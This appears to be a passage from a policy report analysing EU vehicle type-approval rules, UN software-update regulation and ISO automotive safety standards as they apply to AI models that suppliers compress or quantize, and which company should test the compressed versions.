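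The European Commission does not seem to have adopted any vehicle rules under these paragraphs by early December 2026. It had adopted two relevant acts in March. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set requirements for cars that park themselves. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added those systems and certain driver assistance systems to the list of requirements for approving a whole car. Neither act mentions the AI Act in its recitals, and neither had to, because the duty began four months later.

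Machinery moved to Section B in July. The Commission must adopt machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicles have no such deadline, only a recital that sector laws will incorporate the requirements "in due course". The machinery rules must also reflect the Act's duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, while the paragraphs for vehicles refer only to the requirements for the system itself. Because the vehicle paragraphs don't mention Article 25, the Commission could follow them fully without obliging a chip vendor to tell a carmaker how it calibrated a model.

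### Testing on public roads

Article 60a lets EU countries allow companies to test high-risk AI in vehicles under real-world conditions. A country that does so must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a testing plan with the national authority. Most of the safeguards for testing other high-risk AI also apply, including a time limit, normally six months. Legislators left out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, presumably because the effects of a collision can't be reversed.

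Tests under Article 60a check whether a system meets the AI Act's requirements. Those requirements don't yet bind the carmaker directly, so the tests mainly serve to collect evidence for future vehicle rules. The article also covers only testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably doesn't let a carmaker test an update on its customers' cars.

The consolidated text of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 (European Union, 2024) lets a manufacturer apply for individual approval of a prototype that it uses on the road for a specific test program. With this approval, a carmaker could test two versions of its AI model on the same routes before deciding which to ship.

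### When a supplier holds an approval

Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, a law firm's guide, explains that vehicles, systems, components and "separate technical units" all need approval before they go on sale. Under Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer is responsible to the authority for every aspect of the approval and for making each car match the approved type, even if other companies did part of the design and construction. A carmaker therefore still answers to the authority when a chip vendor has quantized the model.

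A supplier can hold an approval for its own part. For example, a lamp maker can get a component approval for a headlamp and sell the headlamp to several carmakers. A part can also be approved as a separate technical unit, but only for specified vehicle types. The hardware maker's car computer might have an approval for electromagnetic compatibility, which shows that it neither causes nor suffers from harmful interference. But that approval is not evidence of how the model running on the computer reacts when a child steps into the road. EU vehicle law has no approval for model weights on their own.

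A software company comes closer to holding the important approval if it supplies the whole driving system. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles treat the hardware and software that drive the car as a system with its own type approval. Vehicle law also allows approval in stages, so a company that installs its driving system in another maker's van can be the manufacturer for that stage and answer for the parts it added or modified. The model developer and the chip vendor in the running example supply too little of the car for either route.

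### Sending a smaller model to cars already on the road

Suppose the authority approved the car with the pruned driving model stored in about 3 gigabytes, at 4 bits per weight. A year later the carmaker wants memory for another feature, so it sends owners a 3-bit version that takes up about 2.25 gigabytes.

UN Regulation 156, which is part of EU type approval, governs software updates for vehicles. According to its text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, software consists of "digital data and instruction". This seems to include model weights, whose status is less certain under product liability and cybersecurity law. A change to configuration parameters can also be an update, so storing the key-value cache at lower precision would count even if the weights stayed the same.

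The carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can inspect the procedures at any time. The procedures must let the carmaker identify every version of the relevant software and any other systems that depend on the one it is updating. If the emergency brakes use the driving model's detections, the carmaker has to consider the brakes when it updates the model.

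Each approval can have a software identification number (RXSWIN), which the carmaker defines to represent all the software relevant to that approval. The carmaker must be able to check that the software in the car matches the number. The number has to change if an update leads to an extended or new approval, but it can stay the same if the carmaker decides that the 3-bit model requires neither. An inspector who reads the unchanged number from the car might not realize that the weights have changed, although the carmaker's records would show it.

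*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published by UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, lists three effects the carmaker must check for before releasing an update.

| Possible effect on the approval | The 3-bit driving model |
|---|---|
| Entries in the approval documents need to change | Likely if they describe the model's precision or its test results |
| Earlier test results no longer cover the car | Depends on how closely the new model's behavior matches the old one's |
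| A change to the car's functions affects the approval | Less likely, because the model is meant to do the same job |

Once the carmaker reports a change to the approval documents, the authority decides whether to revise the paperwork, extend the approval after further tests or require a new approval. But the carmaker first assesses whether an update requires such a change, and if it concludes that the update doesn't, it may have nothing to report.

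The hardest judgment is whether the old tests still cover the car. On a strict view, they don't, because they tested a different set of weights. On a more lenient view, they do if new comparisons show no meaningful difference in behavior. The regulation doesn't specify how much behavior may change. It also has no exception for planned modifications like the AI Act's, so a carmaker can't rely on having announced the 3-bit version in advance.

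A few runs on a test track can't show that a model reliably detects wheelchair users. A model that misses one in ten would still brake correctly in all ten of ten runs about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To show with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100, the carmaker would need about 300 independent encounters without a miss. Simulations and stored camera images can supply that many. These tests are better evidence if the carmaker runs the model on the processor used in the car, since Shin found that the same file can produce different outputs on different chips.

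For every update, Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to record the purpose, the systems that the update may affect, which of those systems have approvals, and whether it asked an authority to approve the update. The carmaker must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation. Somebody therefore has to test the 3-bit model, a step that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require. But Regulation 156 doesn't prescribe a comparison with the earlier model or separate results for rare objects, so what the carmaker finds depends largely on which tests it chooses.

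Countries are still revising these rules. *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would add software identification and update provisions to the UN rules on driver assistance and automated lane keeping. Manufacturers would have to give testing organizations test reports and information about the hardware and software that influence performance. Another document in the GlobalAutoRegs archive raises the question of whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the manufacturer's software register. If a car approved in the Netherlands crashed in Spain, the answer could determine how quickly Spanish officials found out about the 3-bit model.

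### Evidence for different levels of automation

Which other rules apply to the driving model depends on how much of the driving it does.

| Rule | What the car does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Helps steer and brake while the driver supervises | In force; applies in the EU if the carmaker fits such a system |
| UN Regulation 157 | Drives itself in its lane until it asks the driver to take over | In force |
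| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Drives without supervision in a set area, on a set route or while parking | In force; limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, except for parking |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Performs the whole driving task within defined conditions | Waiting for the objection period to end |

Driver assistance relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes. That protection is weaker after an update that makes the car worse at detecting wheelchair users, because the driver may have no reason to expect the change. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to tell owners about changes to the car's functions, but it might not have to tell them about a more compressed model that performs the same functions.

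*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to show that an unsupervised driving system is free of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher for passengers and other road users than it would be with a human driver in comparable situations. The manufacturer must document how the system performs in normal traffic, in critical situations such as heavy rain or low sun, and when something breaks. It must also have a safety management system, justify any simulations it relies on, and report data from cars in use.

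These rules distinguish malfunctions from cases where the system works as designed but isn't good enough, and they give missed detections as an example of the second. Compression is likely to cause harm in this second way. The 3-bit model may fail to recognize a person even when every chip and camera in the car is working properly.

The parking rules show how such a failure could affect an approval. The carmaker specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect. Testers then place an object of that size in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can add scenarios. If the 4-bit model detected a small child and the 3-bit model doesn't, the old test results no longer apply to the car. The carmaker would have to fix the model or withhold the update, since the car must avoid hitting anyone who crosses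 its path.

On 24 June 2026, countries voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within the six months allowed by the United Nations' notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The EU may then have to add it to its own list of requirements for whole vehicles, as it did with Regulation 171. A parallel set of global technical rules is intended for countries with other certification systems.

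GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the new regulation relies more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This approach could suit compressed models well. A carmaker whose safety case contains only results for the 4-bit model would have to explain why those results also apply to the 3-bit model. But the authority needs enough expertise to challenge that explanation, and monitoring detects some failures only after they have happened on the road. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

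### Cabin assistants, apps and aftermarket devices

FEV's voice-controlled dashboard probably has no safety function. The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in the vehicle, so the AI Act's general rules apply to the dashboard directly. For example, its provider must make sure users know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. But neither the Act nor vehicle approval law specifically requires anyone to check whether quantization has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

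The carmaker still has to record a dashboard update and confirm that it doesn't affect any approved system. Confirming this is harder if the assistant can switch off the headlights or shares a processor with the driving function.

A cabin assistant can face stricter direct rules than the driving model. If it infers the driver's emotions from voice or facial expressions, it would normally be high-risk under Annex III, which lists emotion recognition. The full requirements would apply to it directly from 2 December 2027, while the vehicle rules for the driving model would still be pending. Detecting tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition.

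The carmaker has less control over third-party apps. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires the carmaker to secure any part of the car's software environment that runs them. That should help stop an app from interfering with the brakes, but it doesn't make the carmaker responsible for the quality of the app's advice. The approval is even less likely to cover an app that runs on the driver's phone and only uses the car's screen.

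Some aftermarket devices, such as a camera that a driver buys separately to warn of pedestrians, might not be covered by either the AI Act's high-risk requirements or vehicle approval. If the camera counts as a safety component of the car, the AI Act may leave it to vehicle law. Regulation 2018/858 requires authorization for aftermarket parts that could seriously endanger essential vehicle systems, but only if the Commission has listed that kind of part.

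### One answerable company, many suppliers

Holding one company responsible simplifies enforcement. If an authority finds that the 3-bit model fails to detect wheelchair users, it can order the carmaker to act without first working out whether pruning, fine-tuning or quantization caused the problem. The carmaker also has a strong incentive to prevent such problems, because the Commission can fine it up to €30,000 per noncompliant vehicle, or €300 million for 10,000 cars. For automated parking, the carmaker is solely responsible for compliance even if another company, such as a garage operator, helps run the system.

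The objection is that a carmaker can be answerable for a model it knows little about. It may receive only a compiled 3-bit file, with no access to the 16-bit original or the calibration samples. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers or their suppliers to provide enough confidential information for the approval checks. This helps the authority, but it doesn't clearly entitle the carmaker to the same information.

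The EU's automated-driving rules go further by requiring the manufacturer to have arrangements with every organization involved in developing the system, including suppliers. These may be contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system. A carmaker can negotiate them with its chip vendor, but can hardly do so with the developer of a downloaded model. The duty falls only on the manufacturer, so a vendor that refuses to cooperate breaks no vehicle rule.

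Seeing the model's weights might not help the carmaker much, because engineers can't reliably predict a driving model's mistakes by reading them. The carmaker would benefit more from having the earlier version of the model and the kind of conversion records that the triage provider needs. A large carmaker can make these a condition of purchase, but a small one may not be able to.

The case for making one company answerable is therefore strong, but it does not justify leaving suppliers without duties of their own. The law could require the chip vendor to hand over its conversion records, and an authority could still hold the carmaker responsible for the whole car. Until vehicle law has an equivalent of the supplier agreement in Article 25(4), carmakers depend on purchase contracts and voluntary engineering standards.

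## How automotive standards divide safety work among suppliers

Carmakers and their suppliers decide who checks which part of a car using a method from ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Newer ISO documents extend the method to systems that cause harm without breaking down, to AI and to automated driving. A carmaker can use ISO 26262 and these newer documents together to get much of the information about an adapted model that vehicle approval law doesn't require suppliers to provide.

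### Hazards and integrity levels

The safety work starts with a function of the whole vehicle, such as automatic braking. The company responsible for it, normally the carmaker, lists the ways the function could malfunction and the situations in which a malfunction would be dangerous. For each combination, engineers rate how badly people could be hurt (severity, up to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, up to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (controllability, up to C3).

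These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development, and dangers below level A need only ordinary quality management. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: a total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

If a computing fault stops a car from braking for a pedestrian in town, the severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. When the car drives itself and nobody is watching the road, controllability is C3, and the total of 10 means ASIL D. When nearly every driver would notice and brake in time, controllability is C1 and the result is ASIL B. A chip vendor therefore can't work out the level from the model or the chip alone.

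The carmaker turns each hazard into a safety goal and then into requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. Suppliers receive these requirements along with their automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). For ASIL D, the standard suggests that random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. It has no comparable figure for how often a neural network may fail to detect a person, so a chip can meet the hardware target while running a model that often misses people.

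### The development interface agreement

When companies share development, ISO 26262 requires each customer and supplier to make a development interface agreement. The agreement names the people responsible for safety on each side, assigns the activities, and lists the documents each company must hand over. The supplier must also report safety problems that it or its subcontractors discover during the work. Suppliers make similar agreements with their own suppliers, so the duties can extend down the chain.

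For the driving function in the running example, such agreements could secure the same kinds of conversion records that the triage provider needs. The agreements have to cover the companies that do the work. According to *Optimizing AI models for automotive SoCs*, the supplier Bosch adapts neural networks to car chips with its own tools, which include quantization, and considers perception quality as well as speed. An agreement with the chip vendor alone would not cover Bosch's work.

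The developer of a downloaded model is unlikely to sign an agreement dividing the safety work, so whoever brings the model into the project has to supply the missing evidence. ISO 26262 has a procedure for qualifying existing software, but it depends on a specification of what the software should do. A general-purpose model rarely has one precise enough to test against.

### Parts designed on assumptions

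A chip vendor usually designs a processor before it knows which cars will contain it, so it can't start from a particular car's hazards. ISO 26262 lets the vendor develop the processor as a "safety element out of context". The vendor assumes a use, such as an ASIL D driving function, and works out what that use would require of the processor. It also makes assumptions about the rest of the car, for example that a separate circuit will restart the processor if it stops responding.

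The vendor records these assumptions in a safety manual. The company that builds the processor into a system must confirm that each one is true of that system. If one isn't, someone has to change the processor or the system and show that the combination is still safe.

NVIDIA uses this approach for its software that runs neural networks in cars. TensorRT is the company's software for optimizing and running neural networks. NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* refers developers to a tools manual for its "Deep Learning Inference SEooC 2.2" (SEooC means safety element out of context).

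The integrator has to read such manuals closely, as a recent change shows. In its July release notes, NVIDIA (2026) announced support for a 4-bit number format in the safety version of TensorRT. The format has no codes for infinity or "not a number", which programs often use to flag a failed calculation, so NVIDIA defines separate error handling in its safety guide. If an integrator's monitoring software checks only for the usual codes, it might miss a failure.

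Some of these manuals are available only to customers. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is there a Safety Manual available for ISO26262 use*, gavin.mccall asked for an earlier product's manual. NVIDIA replied that the public download was not a safety release and told the developer to contact a representative. A start-up that builds a prototype with the public version might therefore design it without having seen the manual's assumptions.

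### Can engineers trust the converter?

Even if a quantizer or compiler runs only on an engineer's computer, its errors can end up in the car. ISO 26262 requires engineers to evaluate any software tool that could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. They then consider how likely later steps are to prevent or catch the error.

| Could a fault in the tool affect safety? | Chance that later steps catch it | Tool confidence level | Does the tool need qualification? |
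|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 | Yes, by stricter methods at high ASILs |

The chip company NXP has published slides that apply this procedure to a tool for configuring the low-level software on its chips. The slides list possible errors and a check for each. One error is a faulty conversion from one file format to another, which engineers can catch by generating the configuration from both formats and comparing the results. NXP concludes that the tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification.

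A quantizer can affect safety, so its tool confidence level (TCL) depends on the checks engineers run afterwards. If the app integrator runs the original and 8-bit models on the same images, using the car's own chip, and compares the results for each type of pedestrian, it has a good case for TCL1. If it compares only average accuracy, it would notice a severe failure like the one in Shin's test, where a compiler discarded the quantization settings, but it could easily miss the changed decisions that Rane found in models with almost the same accuracy as before. TCL3 would then be the safer rating. The vendor can supply evidence about its tool, but it can't determine the level without knowing the customer's tests.

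Qualifying a tool gives engineers confidence that it works as specified, but a quantizer that rounds exactly as specified can still make a model worse.

### What chip vendors certify and what they leave to customers

NVIDIA (2025) reports in a product brief that its DriveOS 6.0 car software received ASIL D certification from the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Burke had announced earlier, in *Safe Travels*, that version 5.2 met the requirements for ASIL B. The July 2026 release notes are for version 7.2.5, so a carmaker has to check that the certificate covers the version it uses.

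The notes also show that NVIDIA's package for the safety version of QNX, an operating system used in cars, contains the runtime, which executes the finished model, and the files and instructions programmers need to use it. The builder, which turns a customer's model into that finished form, comes in other packages. Engineers can develop on ordinary platforms with a stand-in called the proxy runtime, which NVIDIA says "is not certified itself".

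A successful build shows that the safety runtime should be able to execute the model, but it doesn't show that the model recognizes pedestrians. Earlier versions first compared a model with a fixed list of permitted operations. Since version 11, acceptance has depended only on the builder, which rejects a model if it can't find a suitable routine for one of the operations.

In the software's developer guide, NVIDIA (2026) tells engineers to calibrate the model before they export it to TensorRT, for example with Model Optimizer, a separate tool. NVIDIA asks for representative calibration data, but the customer has to choose the images and decide how much accuracy loss to accept.

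The customer also has to keep testing. A model built for one version of the safety runtime doesn't work with the next, so a carmaker that updates the runtime must rebuild its models, and the rebuilt models may not behave exactly like the old ones.

The release notes list an unresolved accuracy problem with some object detectors. When several candidate objects have similar scores, small numerical differences can change which of them the model selects. The most confident detections remain accurate, and NVIDIA advises customers to evaluate those or to measure accuracy in their application. A carmaker should measure accuracy in the application, because a half-hidden pedestrian may not be among the most confident detections.

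NVIDIA plans to add a checker that runs each compiled routine on the car's hardware and compares the output with an independent calculation on an ordinary processor. This should expose faulty arithmetic but probably not badly chosen calibration images, because both calculations would presumably use the same scales derived from those images.

Other companies' statements also concern chips, runtimes and tools. VeriSilicon (2025) announced an ASIL B certificate for the design of a neural processor. NXP's *eIQ® Auto Machine Learning (ML) Toolkit* page calls the runtime "automotive qualified" but separately lists the tools for optimizing and compiling models. Qualcomm (2025) says its chips and software together support "a fully certified system", while its *Snapdragon Ride* page says only that the company develops the chips in alignment with ISO 26262 and that third parties evaluate them. ETAS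 (2026), a software company owned by Bosch, says its tool for preparing AI models for small car processors can be used in projects subject to ISO 26262. None of these statements covers the accuracy of a customer's model after quantization.

An inspection of the customer's system could fill that gap. NVIDIA runs a laboratory that inspects partners' software and systems on its platform. The laboratory is accredited for ISO 26262, the newer standards on AI and intended functions, and several UN vehicle regulations. Because NVIDIA also sells the platform, a carmaker might want an outside inspection as well.

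### When nothing malfunctions

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are dangers that can arise even when a system works as its engineers built it, as when a detector overlooks a crouching child. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual pose, that expose a weakness in the system. They improve the function or restrict where it operates, and search for unknown dangers by driving and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

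Engineers following this method sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Compressing the model can make a scenario's recorded category wrong. If the original model reliably detected crouching children, the project's records will list crouching children as a known, safe scenario. After quantization the scenario may be hazardous, but the records won't change unless somebody retests it.

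### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It leaves hazard analysis at the vehicle level. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to fit every case, so the document focuses on helping each project build an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI in the car.

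Its chapter on data treats a dataset much like a safety-related part. Engineers analyze what could go wrong with it, write requirements, then design, assemble, check and maintain it. A requirement could specify how many images must show people who are crouching, lying down or partly hidden. Calibration images deserve the same care, although there are far fewer of them.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers what happens after sale. Under its process, companies collect data from cars in use, evaluate the risk, and periodically reconsider the assurance argument. If they retrain the model, they validate and approve it again before sending it to cars.

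An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft comes closest to addressing compression. Its headings cover demonstrating safety in the "target execution environment" (the chip and software that run the model), optimizing parameters, distillation, and analyzing differences. The drafters evidently regarded the step from the trained model to the chip as a safety matter. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

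Another chapter covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. But according to ISO's summary, the document has no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI. A supplier that uses a large model to label its pedestrian images therefore has to devise its own checks on the labels.

### Automated driving and the coming revisions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on the driving system as a whole, covering safe design, verification, validation and the period after sale. HORIBA MIRA, the engineering company that led the British delegation, explains in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* that the specification applies to features at levels 3 and 4, where the car takes over the driving under certain conditions. One annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

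ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025. On a literal reading, a carmaker could replace the model in such a system with a more compressed one in 2027 without having to follow the specification.

ISO has decided to revise both documents. According to ISO's entries, ISO/TS 5083 reached that stage on 1 December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026. The first editions remain current.

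### A pedestrian detector after 8-bit conversion

A hypothetical supplier sells a carmaker a pedestrian detector. The supplier trains the model at full precision, then converts it to 8 bits with the chip vendor's tool. Its test set contains 20,000 pedestrians, 400 of them in rare poses such as crouching, lying down or bending over a stroller.

| Version | All pedestrians detected | Rare poses detected |
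|---|---|---|
| Original | 19,600 of 20,000 (98.0%) | 372 of 400 (93%) |
| 8-bit | 19,520 of 20,000 (97.6%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |

Overall detection falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but rare poses account for 72 of the 80 additional misses.

The supplier had calibrated the model with 500 images of people standing and walking. In one layer, these images produced values of up to 6.0. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the converter set the scale to 6.0 / 127, or about 0.047. A crouching person produces a value of 9.0 in that layer. Dividing by the scale gives about 190, which the software cuts to 127, so the next layer receives 6.0 instead of 9.0.

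The converter worked correctly, but the calibration images were wrongly assumed to represent everyone the detector had to recognize. The chip vendor's manual should have stated that assumption, and the interface agreement should have named the company that would confirm it. The dataset requirements should have listed the rare poses. The supplier made the mistake if the manual specified representative images, but the vendor contributed to it if the manual recommended any 500 images.

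To check whether calibration is the cause, the supplier can add rare poses to the calibration set and convert the model again. If detection doesn't recover, 8 bits may be too few for this model, which would be a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. The conversion tool might also have a fault, in which case ISO 26262 applies and its vendor should warn other customers.

After the repair, three levels need new tests.

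| Level | Who tests | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The detector's supplier | Compares the original with the new 8-bit version on the car's chip and reports misses by pose |
| System | The company that combines the detector with the other sensors and the brakes | Replays recorded and simulated journeys and measures when the system decides to brake |
| Vehicle | The carmaker | Repeats track tests with dummies in rare poses, updates the safety argument and checks whether the type approval still covers the car |

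The component test can't show how dangerous the original loss was. Suppose the car brakes once the detector has found a person in three consecutive frames. If the detector missed people at random, it would need an average of 3.5 frames at a detection rate of 93 percent and 5.5 frames at 75 percent. At 50 kilometers per hour and 30 frames per second, the car would travel just under a meter during the two extra frames.

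But the misses probably aren't random. If the detector fails because of a person's pose, it may miss that person in frame after frame, and the car may not brake at all unless another sensor reacts. Engineers have to replay whole sequences to find out whether this happens.

### The standards' legal force

Companies can normally choose whether to follow these documents, and ISO's forewords refer to "the voluntary nature of standards", but a contract can make them binding. If a carmaker's purchase terms require ISO 26262, a supplier that skips the tool evaluation is in breach. Approval authorities can also accept work done under the standards as evidence of safety, although a certificate for a chip or a runtime doesn't replace the vehicle's type approval.

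Following a standard helps a manufacturer in court but may not be enough. In a 2009 airbag case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a carmaker must take the safety measures that current science and technology make possible, even if they go beyond industry custom. A company that ignored a widely used standard would be in an even weaker position, because the injured person could point to the precautions it left out.

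ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 required less agreement within ISO than a full international standard does, so a court might give them less weight as a description of normal practice. They could still be evidence of what experts knew. After ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, a carmaker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the need to revalidate an AI model after changing it.

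### Whether the method works for language models

Parts of the method suit any kind of model. A carmaker can use an interface agreement to get the conversion records for a language model, and engineers can evaluate a 4-bit quantizer as they would any other tool.

Hazard analysis is harder because it starts from a defined function, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one until somebody puts it in a product. A developer could treat its model as a safety element out of context, but only by assuming particular uses, such as drivers asking about the owner's manual in English. A carmaker that offered the assistant in Polish would then have to produce its own safety evidence for that use.

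Traffic situations, like conversations with an AI model, can't all be listed in advance, which is one reason ISO 21448 exists. But a carmaker can record journeys to estimate how often dangerous situations arise, and people mostly agree on what a car should do when a child runs into the road. Conversations are harder to sample. Users who attempt jailbreaks choose the prompts most likely to work, so how often those prompts appear in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate abuse.

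The most promising solution is to limit what the model can do. Suppose a voice assistant can request only 40 vehicle functions, and a simple program outside the model blocks dangerous requests, such as switching off the headlights at night. Engineers can test the program on all 40 requests under the relevant driving conditions, even though they can't list everything a driver might say. The program then has to meet the safety requirements for those functions, so an error caused by quantizing the model matters much less. This works only if the model can't bypass the program or take processing time from other safety functions.

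A separate program offers less protection for the driving function in the running example. It can reject a path toward a pedestrian the sensors have detected, but it can't protect someone every part of the system has missed. A similar safeguard would be even harder to build for the triage device, which the automotive standards don't cover. A program can recognize a few danger signs, such as very low blood pressure, but it can't generally tell whether "not urgent" is wrong without making a clinical judgment of its own. The maker would have to limit which symptoms and patients the device accepts, and test the compressed model itself across that range.

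## Where the duty to test could attach

Lawmakers could make one company responsible for testing whether a compressed model is still safe, or divide the job among several. They could require the developer to test the compressed versions it expects others to make, any company that changes the model to test the result, or the company that markets the finished product to test everything in it. They could also require each company to test its own part and pass the evidence along.

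### Asking the developer

Williams and colleagues expect that rules for developers will have to address changes that others make to a model. A developer would work out which changes are likely to make its model unacceptably risky, guard against them where it can, and state the limits within which its safety evidence holds. Williams and colleagues compare this to US food law, which requires the maker of an additive to give food producers directions that keep its use within safe limits. For a language model, the developer might name two quantization methods it has tested at 8 bits and warn that it has no results for 4 bits.

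The developer could also leave a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer. If a product is allowed to give harmful answers to at most 4 percent of a set of test prompts, a developer that releases its model at 2 percent leaves room for compression to double the rate. This works only if the developer knows roughly how much damage compression can do. No realistic margin would cover Kadadekar's worst 4-bit version, in which refusals fell by 68 points.

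The developer has the training data, the original test set and usually the most money. But it doesn't control what happens to the weights after release, and it can't test a triage model that another company will fine-tune next year.

### Asking whoever makes the change

Aviation regulators place the duty to test on whoever modifies the aircraft. A company that wants to add winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft as well as the new part. By analogy, a chip vendor that distributes a 4-bit model would have to show how quantization affected the model's answers, not only that the converter rounds correctly.

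A modifier knows what it changed and can often undo it. But its test goes out of date when the next company changes the model. In the running example, the chip vendor, the hardware maker and the app integrator would all test in turn, and only the last test would apply to the final product. It is also unclear who the modifier is when an integrator runs a vendor's converter on its own computer. The integrator chose the settings, so it would probably have the duty, even if the vendor's software caused the problem.

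Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on developers, watch for harm, and regulate some modifiers later if necessary, rather than put this duty on every modifier. In their sketch, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such a modifier would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

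A warning from the developer would count as a reason to suspect a problem, so a published warning about 4-bit versions would put a chip vendor on notice. Without one, a vendor that never tests its files might have no such reason, and the proposal would give it little incentive to look. The proposal also mainly addresses dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and an 8-billion-parameter model might not be regulated at all.

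### Asking the company that markets the product

The AI Act's high-risk rules and vehicle approval law already work mostly this way. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) defends the approach for the period before sale, because naming one responsible company saves the others from duplicating compliance work. That company knows who will use the product and for what, and it can refuse to ship a version that fails testing.

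They would loosen the roles after sale, when harm may arise in ways nobody foresaw and fixed roles encourage companies to blame each other. Every company in the chain would then have to make sure that it and the others had the information needed to comply with the rules and resolve incidents quickly. If the triage device started missing heart attacks, the chip vendor couldn't refuse to help by saying that the integrator was the provider.

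### Dividing the work

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues for dividing duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it and who benefits. On this view, the developer looks for general hazards and fixes basic flaws, the integrator validates the model for its particular use, and the hospital monitors its performance. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar division, in which the developer tests the base model and the modifier tests the adapted one.

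Teichmann's list of companies has no obvious place for a chip vendor that quantizes a model without training it. But under the same principles, the vendor would fairly clearly have a duty to test. It controls the converter, can foresee that rounding may change a model's behavior, sells more chips because models run on them, and has the engineers and hardware to run the tests.

| Who tests | Control over the shipped version | Information | Cost and duplicated work | Ability to pay |
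|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little after release | Knows the original model, but not the product | One test can serve many customers, but many versions may never ship | Usually high, but low for some open-source developers |
| Each modifier | Only over its own change | Knows its settings, but perhaps not the original test results | Later changes make earlier tests out of date | Ranges from hobbyists to large chip companies |
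| Company marketing the product | High | Knows the use and the users, but perhaps not how others changed the model | Tests only what it ships, but competitors repeat similar tests | Often limited, though it can include the cost in the price |
| All of them, each for its own part | Each controls what it tests | Best, if the evidence reaches the next company | Less repetition, but more coordination | Spread across the chain |

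Dividing the work makes the best use of what each company knows, but the vendor might assume that the integrator will test the final model, while the integrator relies on the vendor's results. One company therefore has to be responsible for making sure that somebody has tested the exact version in the product. The company marketing the product is the best choice because it is the only one certain to know which version that is. It could still pay the vendor or a laboratory to run the test.

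Evidence also has to accompany the model. EU food law requires a business to know who supplied an ingredient and which businesses bought it. Williams and colleagues suggest applying this idea to AI, for example by requiring modifiers to record which model they started from and how they changed it. An investigator could then trace a faulty triage device back to a particular conversion.

### What it would cost to test every version

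The number of test prompts depends on how small a change the test has to detect. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts and a company wants to know whether compression has doubled that to 4 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. If each version gets its own independent set of prompts, the number needed per version is

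n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The difference between the rates is squared, so the number of prompts needed rises quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent would take about 3,800 prompts per version.

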